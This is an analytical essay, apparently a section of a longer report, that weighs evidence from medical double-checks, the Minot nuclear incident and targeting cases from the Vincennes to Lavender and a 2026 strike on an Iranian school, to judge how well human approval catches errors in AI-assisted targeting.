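Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were found afterwards, so the higher detection rate is less impressive than it looks. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have surfaced years later, when they were harder to treat, and some might never have surfaced.

MASAI gives good evidence for concentrating second readers on the cases most likely to contain a mistake. It does not show that one officer plus software is as good as two officers, because a radiologist still read every mammogram and the riskiest ones had two readers. The trial also had no group with AI and two readers for everyone, so it cannot show what the second reader would have added to the AI.

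To copy that approach, a military would need a score that predicts which nominations are wrong, which is different from a score for how likely a building is to be a rocket store. The developers of the MASAI software trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including over 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers. No comparable public collection of mistaken targets appears to exist. Even with good data, software can perform differently in daily use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's system at 12 British sites, where the system's threshold had to be reset because the mammograms differed from the earlier ones.

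Software can also be used to raise objections. In a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high enough AI score sent the case to a consensus meeting even if both had cleared it. This method did better than conventional reading. A targeting staff could similarly use a separate program to look for reasons not to strike, such as a clinic next door, and send any it finds to a person.

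### Two nurses checking one dose

The evidence for double-checking medicines is much weaker. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did. That is 29% fewer errors, or one fewer in about 1,160 doses. If the second nurse spent two minutes on each dose, preventing one error would take almost 39 hours of work. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

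A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of its studies either did not define an independent check or did not examine how often nurses made one. The intensive-care study itself found a 30% lower risk of missed doses with double-checking, but nurses may have double-checked different kinds of prescriptions from those they checked alone.

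Two nurses' signatures may record an independent check or what researchers call a primed one, in which the first nurse might hold up a syringe and ask, "Five millilitres, right?" *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or shorten checks, cautions that a record of a completed check does not show which kind took place. People in a targeting cell would recognise the obstacles it lists, which include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the check is unnecessary.

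Hospitals that stopped double-checking have not clearly done worse. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that let one nurse check drugs that previously had to be checked by two. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months the year before. These numbers are far too small to show that one nurse is as safe as two, and they leave out errors that nobody noticed or reported.

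*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborns. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. This could mean that limiting the check to high-risk drugs led nurses to take less care with the others. But units with no double-check did not report significantly more errors than units that checked every drug, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The units with targeted checks may have introduced them because they already had many errors, or they may have reported their errors more honestly.

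Hospitals required second checks of medication for years without finding out whether nurses were checking independently or whether fewer patients came to harm. The medication record therefore does not show that second checks are useless. Even a perfect comparison of the syringe with the prescription would not catch a doctor's mistake in the prescription.

### From Minot to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without anyone on board knowing. The crew was meant to carry 12 cruise missiles without warheads, six on a pylon under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a late change of plan. Staff at Minot decided to send a different pylon whose missiles had parts nearing their expiry date. They updated the movement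 plan but not the documents that crews used each day, which still listed the original pylon, with its warheads in place.

Several checks should then have caught the mistake:

| Stage | What the crew or office had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the storage building | Verify every missile's payload before doing anything else, which takes about 45 minutes | The crew did not check properly, and the towing crew was already hitching up the trailer |
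| Permission to move | Look up the pylon's status | The office gave permission without doing so |
| Towing | Verify the payloads | The crew did not look |
| Handover at the aircraft | Verify the payloads before accepting them | The crew chief accepted the missiles without checking each one |
| Before take-off | Check every missile on both pylons | The radar navigator checked one missile, on the pylon without warheads |
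| Unloading at Barksdale | Look through a small window in each missile | The crew looked and found the warheads |

The account of the navigator comes from *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), which also reports that the bomber stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours before anyone found the warheads. In *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* (Baker, 2007), an Air Force general likewise says that nobody had inspected the pylon with the warheads before the flight.

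The crews skipped the checks mainly because they all believed the missiles were harmless. Missiles with and without warheads looked the same from the outside, and Minot stored both kinds in the same building. Staff had once marked the harmless ones with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. Crews had also started doing jobs in parallel to save time. The Defense Science Board found that some crews did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required a physical check.

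Spencer and colleagues add that the crew chief had no formal duty to check each missile on a flight that everyone expected to be non-nuclear. The Defense Science Board disagrees, because the checklist for these missiles applied regardless of what anyone believed was inside. On either account, people had begun to skip checks because they expected a particular result.

If each of the four payload checks at Minot failed one time in ten, and the failures were unrelated, all four would fail once in 10,000 moves. That calculation doesn't hold when the checkers share a mistaken belief, whether they are checking payloads at Minot or targets, because the same belief can cause every check to fail.

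The crew at Barksdale presumably expected harmless missiles too and had no better information, but it found the warheads because its members followed the checklist and looked. This limits the argument for giving checkers different sources of information. When the evidence of a mistake is in front of them, checkers can catch it by examining it, whatever they believe beforehand.

### Counting unauthorised acts that did not happen

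At Minot, successive checks by separate crews failed. Because nobody was trying to steal the warheads, the incident provides little evidence about whether the two-person rule stops thieves or saboteurs. No one is publicly known to have detonated or launched an American nuclear weapon without authority, but that record is hard to credit to one rule. Screening, guards and locks protect the same weapons, and a would-be saboteur who gives up because of the rule leaves no trace.

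Events this rare are hard to study statistically. If a military recorded no unauthorised acts in 10,000 opportunities, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Measuring the rule's effect would also require a comparison group of nuclear weapons that people could handle alone, which no responsible government would allow. The rule is still sensible, because the harm from an unauthorised act would be enormous and requiring a second person adds little burden.

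### How far these records carry over to targeting

| Kind of check | Whether the truth emerges | Time available | Deliberate deception | Cost of wrongly stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a mammogram | Usually, through biopsies and years of follow-up | The result can wait | None | More tests and worry |
| Checking a dose | Often, but staff may miss or not report an error | Usually minutes | Rare | A late dose, occasionally dangerous |
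| Checking a missile's payload | Yes, by looking inside | About 45 minutes for the first check | None at Minot, but an insider could try | A late flight |
| Approving a planned strike | Often not | Hours or days | Likely | Delay, usually recoverable |
| Approving a strike on a mobile launcher | Often not | Minutes or less | Likely | The launcher may fire or escape |

The screening results are most relevant to planned strikes on buildings, where the mistake may be innocent and visible in the file. They are a poor guide to decoys, because radiologists do not face an opponent trying to deceive them. An enemy can park a fake launcher where a drone will photograph it, and the fake may well fool both officers.

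The other large difference is the consequence of a false alarm. Screening programmes can tolerate six or seven false alarms for each extra cancer found because a recalled woman gets a better test. In the Dutch study, 69% of the women whom only the second reader recalled needed more imaging but no biopsy. If the second person refused to approve a strike on a warehouse, a commander could likewise send a drone to look again, but could seldom do so for a launcher that is about to fire.

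The medication and missile checks were easier than most targeting checks. Nobody was deceiving the checkers, who could compare what was in front of them with a label or look through a window. People still skipped or weakened these checks, which is a reason to expect busy targeting staff to do the same.

### Conditions for an effective second check

The checker has to examine the evidence even when the answer seems obvious. The Defense Science Board recommended that crews compare serial numbers and sign a formal document whenever one crew passed missiles to another. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for land-based missiles. It makes the check harder to skip because the person has to write down something they can learn only by looking. A targeting form could require each reviewer to enter the date of the newest photograph, which the software should not fill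 in.

The checker also needs skill and a way to learn from missed errors. Mammogram readers in England must read at least 5,000 sets of images a year, and their screening programme records cancers that are found later. A targeting reviewer on a short posting may get neither the practice nor the feedback.

Commanders need to find out when people stop checking. In *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, senators observed that Minot had usually received favourable inspection reports. Units could know about an inspection up to 18 months ahead and choose their best people for it. Auditors of targeting decisions should therefore draw their samples without warning.

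Finally, a second check fails if no one reports the error or no one acts on the report. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing, a deputy maintenance chief at Minot noticed that the pylon's number was wrong and did not tell a supervisor. Spencer and colleagues describe a separate incident in which the United States sent Taiwan classified parts for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. Taiwan's government noticed the mistake in January 2007 and reported it repeatedly, but the US government took 14 months to acknowledge it.

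## Case reports from targeting and warning systems up to 2025

Official inquiries and journalists have reconstructed a few decisions in which people checked the output of a military targeting or warning system before anyone fired. These accounts show how officers behave in a real war, which experiments with students cannot. But most of them concern disasters, so they are better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail.

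### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, which combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate data on the airliner and that the mistakes arose as the crew read the data and passed it on.

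| | What the crew told the captain | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Type of aircraft | An Iranian F-14 fighter | Aegis could not identify types |
| Transponder code | Military | Civilian; a military code appeared briefly, probably from another aircraft |
| Altitude | Falling | Rising steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Course | Leaving the air route to attack | Inside the 20-mile-wide civilian route |

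The F-14 label seems to have come from one stray reading. Early in the flight, an operator's equipment picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used. The operator had aimed the equipment at the airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared, and had to move the aim by hand to follow the airliner, so the code may have come from a military plane on the ground. It never reappeared. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room disputed the label.

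The reports of falling altitude are harder to explain. A sailor repeatedly called out, eventually yelling, that the plane was descending and speeding up, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. A medical team that advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure they are under attack misperceive whatever doesn't fit. *The Vicennes incident* explores the simpler possibility that the crew mixed up the airliner's track number with another aircraft's.

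The captain's main adviser on air defence could have caught this mistake. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the console in front of the adviser would have shown the plane climbing. The adviser passed on the report without looking, and later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. The captain, Will Rogers, could not easily check the altitude himself because his large screens did not show it in real time.

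A second commander approved the shot. When the plane was 28 miles away, the Vincennes told the regional task force that it intended to fire on an approaching F-14 unless the plane turned back, and asked for agreement. The task force agreed, provided the ship gave a warning first. In the inquiry's summary of this exchange, nobody mentioned that the identification rested on one reading or that the plane was sending a civilian code, so the second commander was in effect approving the ship's identification of the plane as an F-14.

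Rogers showed some restraint. He held fire when the plane was 20 miles away because the ship had detected no radar signals from it, then fired when it was about ten miles away. He had known about the possible threat for around four minutes. During that time the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of its guns had jammed.

Senior officers disagreed about whether better checking would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought neither mistake was critical, because an unidentified plane from a partly military airfield was still flying towards the ship and not answering warnings. Both men were judging their own armed forces, which gave them a reason to excuse the decision. But Crowe has a point, because if the rules allow a captain to fire on an unidentified aircraft,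 correcting a false identification may not stop the shot.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Vincennes crew misreported accurate data, whereas in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence software misclassified aircraft and its operators accepted the error. American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the software had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

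The control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, MIT Technology Review explains, so operators had little else to check a classification against. Patriot also exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft, which should have provided a separate check. The Defense Science Board found that this identification system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed procedure.

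The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) gives the crew 60 seconds to decide, while ARI gives less than ten. The two figures may be measured from different moments.

Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's testing office, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that even without more time, the operators might have considered how likely an attack was. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be friendly. In about 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms along with the nine real ones, and 82% of its warnings would have been wrong. The actual error rate was clearly much lower, but two of the 11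 targets in these engagements were friendly aircraft.

The Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks for which the Army had prepared. It also worked against the missiles Iraq fired, none of which caused damage or casualties in the areas the Patriots were defending. The Board nevertheless recommended giving operators more control, which would require new displays, training and rules. Without new displays and training, telling operators to be more careful would probably have achieved little.

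### Wrongful strikes without AI

People also choose wrong targets without AI advice, so human approval of AI recommendations has to be compared with unaided human decisions. The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, is a well-known recent example. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, says that Maven had no part in the strike.

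US forces had intelligence that the Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Toyota Corolla in an attack. They followed a white Corolla by drone for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and spent the day driving colleagues around and filling containers with water. The people watching took his stops and the containers as signs of a bomb plot.

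Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily miss the child. He recommended placing someone with the strike team to question its conclusions.

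That recommendation is close to a two-person rule, except that the second person would look for reasons not to strike. Several people had already watched the car for hours. Another viewer who had heard the same intelligence about a white Corolla would probably have thought the driver was a bomber too.

One member of the Maven team claimed that the ten civilians would have lived if the Pentagon had started using AI to analyse its drone video sooner, and blamed resistance at Google for the delay. Software might have spotted the child, but it could also have correctly labelled a white car and some containers, which would have strengthened the mistaken belief. Whether AI would have helped depends on what the military asked it to look for.

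In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Army Ranger, describes a similar failure on the ground in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in on the platoon. The snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. The three sources were probably not independent, since the snipers and gunners knew about the intercepts and would have expected to see the enemy. Ramos thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped, but opposes letting it make the decision.

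A force may also fail to notice its mistake afterwards. In July 2016 American special operations forces bombed what they believed were Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. In an investigation reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, the journalist Azmat Khan found that they had hit houses. If a military counts strikes like this as successes, its records will make unaided human judgment look more accurate than it is.

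### Project Maven's early accuracy

Maven's first users readily distrusted it. In 2017 its developers sent software to Somalia to pick out objects in drone video, but special operators there found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get more out of it. During one live raid, the software detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong.

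In an often-quoted comparison, Maven identified 60% of tanks and human analysts identified 84%. These figures were public by early 2024 and are now very old. They also do not measure how often an approver would notice that the software had mislabelled something.

The comparison is more useful for deciding how to combine people and software in a search. If analysts find 84% of tanks, software finds 60%, and their misses are unrelated, together they find about 94%. The gain would be smaller if both tended to miss the same tanks, such as those under snow.

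Accuracy also depended heavily on location. Models that were right 70% of the time in Afghanistan were right only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. Developers could sometimes fix such problems quickly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that when Maven performed poorly in Ukraine in 2022, American staff had companies retrain the models overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The software can therefore become better or worse than an approver's experience suggests within days.

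No newer public test appears to compare Maven with human analysts on the same images. Manson reports that attempts to put automatic target recognition on drones had not succeeded, although in a summer 2025 demonstration the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Recognising targets from a drone is a different task from sorting satellite pictures at a headquarters, and these results are weak evidence about the system the US military used in 2026.

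Early tests of Maven for targeting included a human check. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 test at an Army base in North Carolina, where software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the target from the images before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. A tank is easy to confirm this way because it is visible in the image.

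Human checks seem to have become quicker as Maven spread. By 2022 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven to help pass up to 267 possible targets a day to Ukraine. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That pace may have been reasonable for tanks on an open road, but it would be much harder to defend for buildings or people, because their role in a war is seldom visible from above.

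### What +972 Magazine's sources said about Lavender

The most detailed account of people approving AI-generated targets comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published with the Hebrew news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for people who behaved and communicated in similar ways. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

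About two weeks into the war, according to these sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, one officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

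This check could not catch the errors that the same officer described as most common. Lavender often identified people by their phones, and a militant might have given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, any of whom would pass the check. A second officer listening for a male voice would have passed them too, so a two-person rule would have prevented almost none of these deaths unless it also changed what the officers checked.

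The army's sample was a form of audit, and it was large enough. With 300 cases and a 10% error rate, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. But when targets later ran short, officers lowered the score a person needed to count as a target, and Lavender then flagged more police officers and civil defence workers. The 90% figure would not have applied to these additional people. One source also objected that the training data had labelled civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives", so the software classified people as militants too broadly from the start.

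Good results also seem to have made the officers less careful. They checked more thoroughly at first but stopped doing so once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time, which is broadly consistent with laboratory studies of automation bias. Maven's users in Somalia, by contrast, had switched off software that was usually wrong.

Some of the officers defended the arrangement, and one argued that in wartime nobody has time to investigate every junior militant. That is a fair objection to the army's older procedure, in which officers cross-checked evidence on each person at length, but not to a shorter check of, say, ten minutes. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,170 hours, which 37 people working 12 hours a day could complete in two weeks.

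Another officer trusted statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This argument is harder to dismiss because human approvers bring anger as well as judgment. Several of the sources described a wish for revenge after Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people on 7 October. But the same people chose Lavender's threshold, so using the software did not remove their anger from the decision.

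### The Israeli reply, and what remains unverified

The Israeli military rejected the account. The IDF wrote in its published response that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm case by case. The version published in The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), also calls some of the claims baseless.

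The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An army can require independent examination in its directives while officers under pressure skip it, and a database that ranks people can serve as a target list if officers treat it as one. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The dispute is mainly about what officers did with the results. The military could help settle it by releasing logs of how long officers took and what they opened.

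*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims about the Israeli systems without access to them. It still concludes that the evidence suggests the tools did more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Neither assessment gives an error rate.

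The sources' timeline also leaves it unclear how many people the army killed after a 20-second check. One source told +972 Magazine that the army stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale after a week or two. Others said approval to adopt Lavender's lists automatically came about two weeks into the war, and another described the list expanding weeks later. Taking 10% of 37,000 does not give the number of people killed by mistake, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list and the list kept changing. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn more generally that outsiders can seldom establish what role AI had in a particular strike.

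### How many civilian deaths the rules allowed

Most of the danger to civilians would have remained even if every target had been correctly identified, because the army was attacking people at home. Other software alerted officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's house. Officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. They said the army had previously allowed no civilian deaths in attacks on junior militants.

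Suppose an army bombs 1,000 homes, each containing one man marked as a militant and ten civilians, and everyone inside dies. If 10% of the men are not militants, the strikes kill 10,100 civilians. An approver who caught every misidentified man would prevent 100 strikes and save 1,100 civilians, or about 11% of the total. The other 9,000 would die in strikes on correctly identified militants. If the army followed a limit of five civilian deaths per strike, it could not carry out any of the 1,000 strikes while the families were at home.

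One officer said that when the permitted number fell to five, attacks became very difficult because the army could not bomb a house with the whole family inside. The limit later rose again.

Evidence for looser limits comes from The New York Times as well as +972's sources. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises its findings. Immediately after the 7 October attack, mid-ranking officers received authority to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the army also struck targets based on less intelligence than in earlier wars. Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* reports that the military acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that its forces had consistently acted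 lawfully.

Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the conflict monitor documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The newspaper used this figure to show the effect of the change. Death counts cannot separate the effect of the limits from that of the software, since both allowed the army to attack more people. But the limits applied whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

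American limits on strikes against the Islamic State were much stricter on paper. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, told an interviewer that the permitted number of civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. He needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The Tokhar bombing, in the same campaign, shows that such a limit restrains an officer only if someone has noticed that the people in the building are civilians.

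Ynetnews describes a separate Israeli limit on civilian deaths per day, which the military later removed. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued that mid-level officers might have interpreted the limit as a quota.

### Stanislav Petrov and the errors that people catch

The best-known case of a person overriding a military machine was on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. The computer rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov had a few minutes to decide, and Soviet ground radars could not yet have detected missiles coming over the horizon. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

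Petrov had no second source to prove the computer wrong. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and flawed. Coyle thought the Patriot crews should have used this kind of reasoning, asking whether the machine's report made sense in the circumstances. The risk is that if an enemy had launched a small first attack, the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a real warning. He later admitted that he had been far from certain.

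The common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably overstates his role. He could not launch weapons and reported to superiors, who would have had to convince the Soviet leadership and could have waited for radar data. Russia's mission to the United Nations insisted in 2006 that no one would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single warning system, though Russia had a reason to present its procedures as safe. Relations with the United States were unusually tense in September 1983, so a warning confirmed by Petrov would still have been very dangerous. Much of the story depends on Petrov's own recollections.

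The public did not hear about the false alarm until the 1990s, after Petrov's former commander described it. Most caught errors get no such publicity. If an officer notices that a target file is out of date and refuses the strike, journalists have no damage to investigate. Suppose two armies each bombed ten wrong buildings in a year, but approvers in one had also refused 90 mistaken nominations, while approvers in the other had refused none. An outsider who counted only wrongful strikes would conclude that human checking worked equally well in both.

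The cases also lack a comparison group, so researchers cannot tell whether ten-minute reviews would have changed the outcome of the first weeks of the Gaza war under the same rules on civilian deaths. Comparing that war with an earlier one does not solve the problem, because the rules, the intelligence and the number of targets changed along with the software.

To get better evidence without removing any existing safeguard, an army could add a review by someone outside the chain of command for a randomly chosen tenth of its planned targets. It could record how often that person stopped a strike that everyone else had approved, and auditors would then have to check whether those refusals were right.

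## The 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The campaign was the largest known US use of AI-assisted targeting, and it took place under a stated policy of human approval. Reporters have since reconstructed two serious errors: a missile strike on a primary school, and a false intelligence report that almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship. In both cases people had chances to check the information first, so the errors can be used to test the proposals for strengthening human approval.

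### What the software did and what people did

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, an average of about 460 a day, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By then Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. Five people familiar with the matter said both militaries were using the Maven Smart System, the battlefield intelligence platform that the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon.

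Officials have described the software's role only in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that troops were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". According to Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said in the sworn declaration about 2,000 targets in 96 hours that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to the work in Maven behind those strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. An officer still has to decide whether a point of interest is a target, but the software has a good deal of influence over what officers find because it directs their attention.

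People were supposed to verify the data behind a target as well as approve the result. The New York Times reported that many officers share this job, and that Central Command's staff must check what they receive from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers should update it with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but in the opening days of a war they sometimes don't.

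Maven also cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Some of the time saved may have come from faster searching, which does civilians no harm, and some from people reading less, but the published accounts do not show how much came from each.

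### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the same block as a Revolutionary Guards navy base. The school building had once been part of the base, but the New York Times found from satellite images that a fence separated the two by 2016. The nearby watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that anyone could also have found the school online.

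At least one American analyst noticed the changes. According to Erfan's summary, the analyst spotted them in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Central Command received DIA data that still labelled the building as a military target, and officers there used that data to create the coordinates for the strike. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. That may be why nobody had corrected the entry.

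Commanders had a warning that the data was old. Citing a CNN report, 袁 (2026) writes in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* that both of the military's target databases carried a warning that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. But Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, and staff had time to update only the ones that seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the war began, some by ten years. A satellite image from December 2025 showed a crowd playing in the schoolyard.

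Two of CNN's unnamed sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings out of "expediency", according to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). The Pentagon has not confirmed this, but the sources' account fits the preliminary findings that The New York Times reported in March.

The warnings seem to have covered many Iranian targets, not just the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes them as alerts built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. An officer who sees the same alert on many targets cannot tell from it which one is a school. Heeding the alerts would have required rechecking much of the target list, and commanders apparently decided they could not wait.

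No published account names the people who reviewed the target or says how long they spent on it. Erfan reports that no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site. The Pentagon had cut the number of these specialists by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. If each person reviewed a target every ten minutes for 12 hours a day, the full team could have reviewed 1,000 fixed targets in less than two days of preparation, while the one remaining specialist would have needed about two weeks. The team's job was to look for civilians, though nobody can be sure that it would have caught the error.

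### The strike and the death toll

Most accounts say that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds during classes. AP (2026) refers more cautiously to at least one American missile. Reuters reported that later satellite images showed signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school. The New York Times found that missiles struck the base again within about two hours.

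Death counts differ, and most come from Iranian authorities. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final figure. The table also uses Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, and The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*.

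| Who gave the count | Number killed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, final count | 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers | Crust News |
| Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |
| Iranian officials, in March | At least 175, most of them children | The New York Times |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | The Times of Israel |
| Bloomberg | At least 123 children | Erfan |

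The prosecutor's count is probably the best of these. It itemises the dead, down to a bus driver and a clinic technician, and it is lower than Iran's earlier totals, which would be unexpected if the government were inflating the number. It also lists 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call the place a girls' school. But AP noted in July that there was still no complete list of the dead. Human Rights Watch matched some names from partial lists with details on body bags and caskets.

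### Whether AI was to blame

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school as a target or misread a picture of it. The wrong label was in the DIA's data, and the building had once been part of a military base. Investigators examined whether AI models or other software had caused the error, and in March officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely. They thought it was an ordinary human mistake.

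By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review had told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. The headline on Erfan's summary, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than the officials did. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) is closer to their account because it lists AI as one of several causes.

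Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company and the officials may both be right, because software can work as intended while its users assume it does something else. If staff checked less because they thought Maven would catch old data, they made an error of omission, as the students in the flight simulator did. However, the commanders had warnings from the databases, so the lack of a warning from Maven cannot be the whole explanation.

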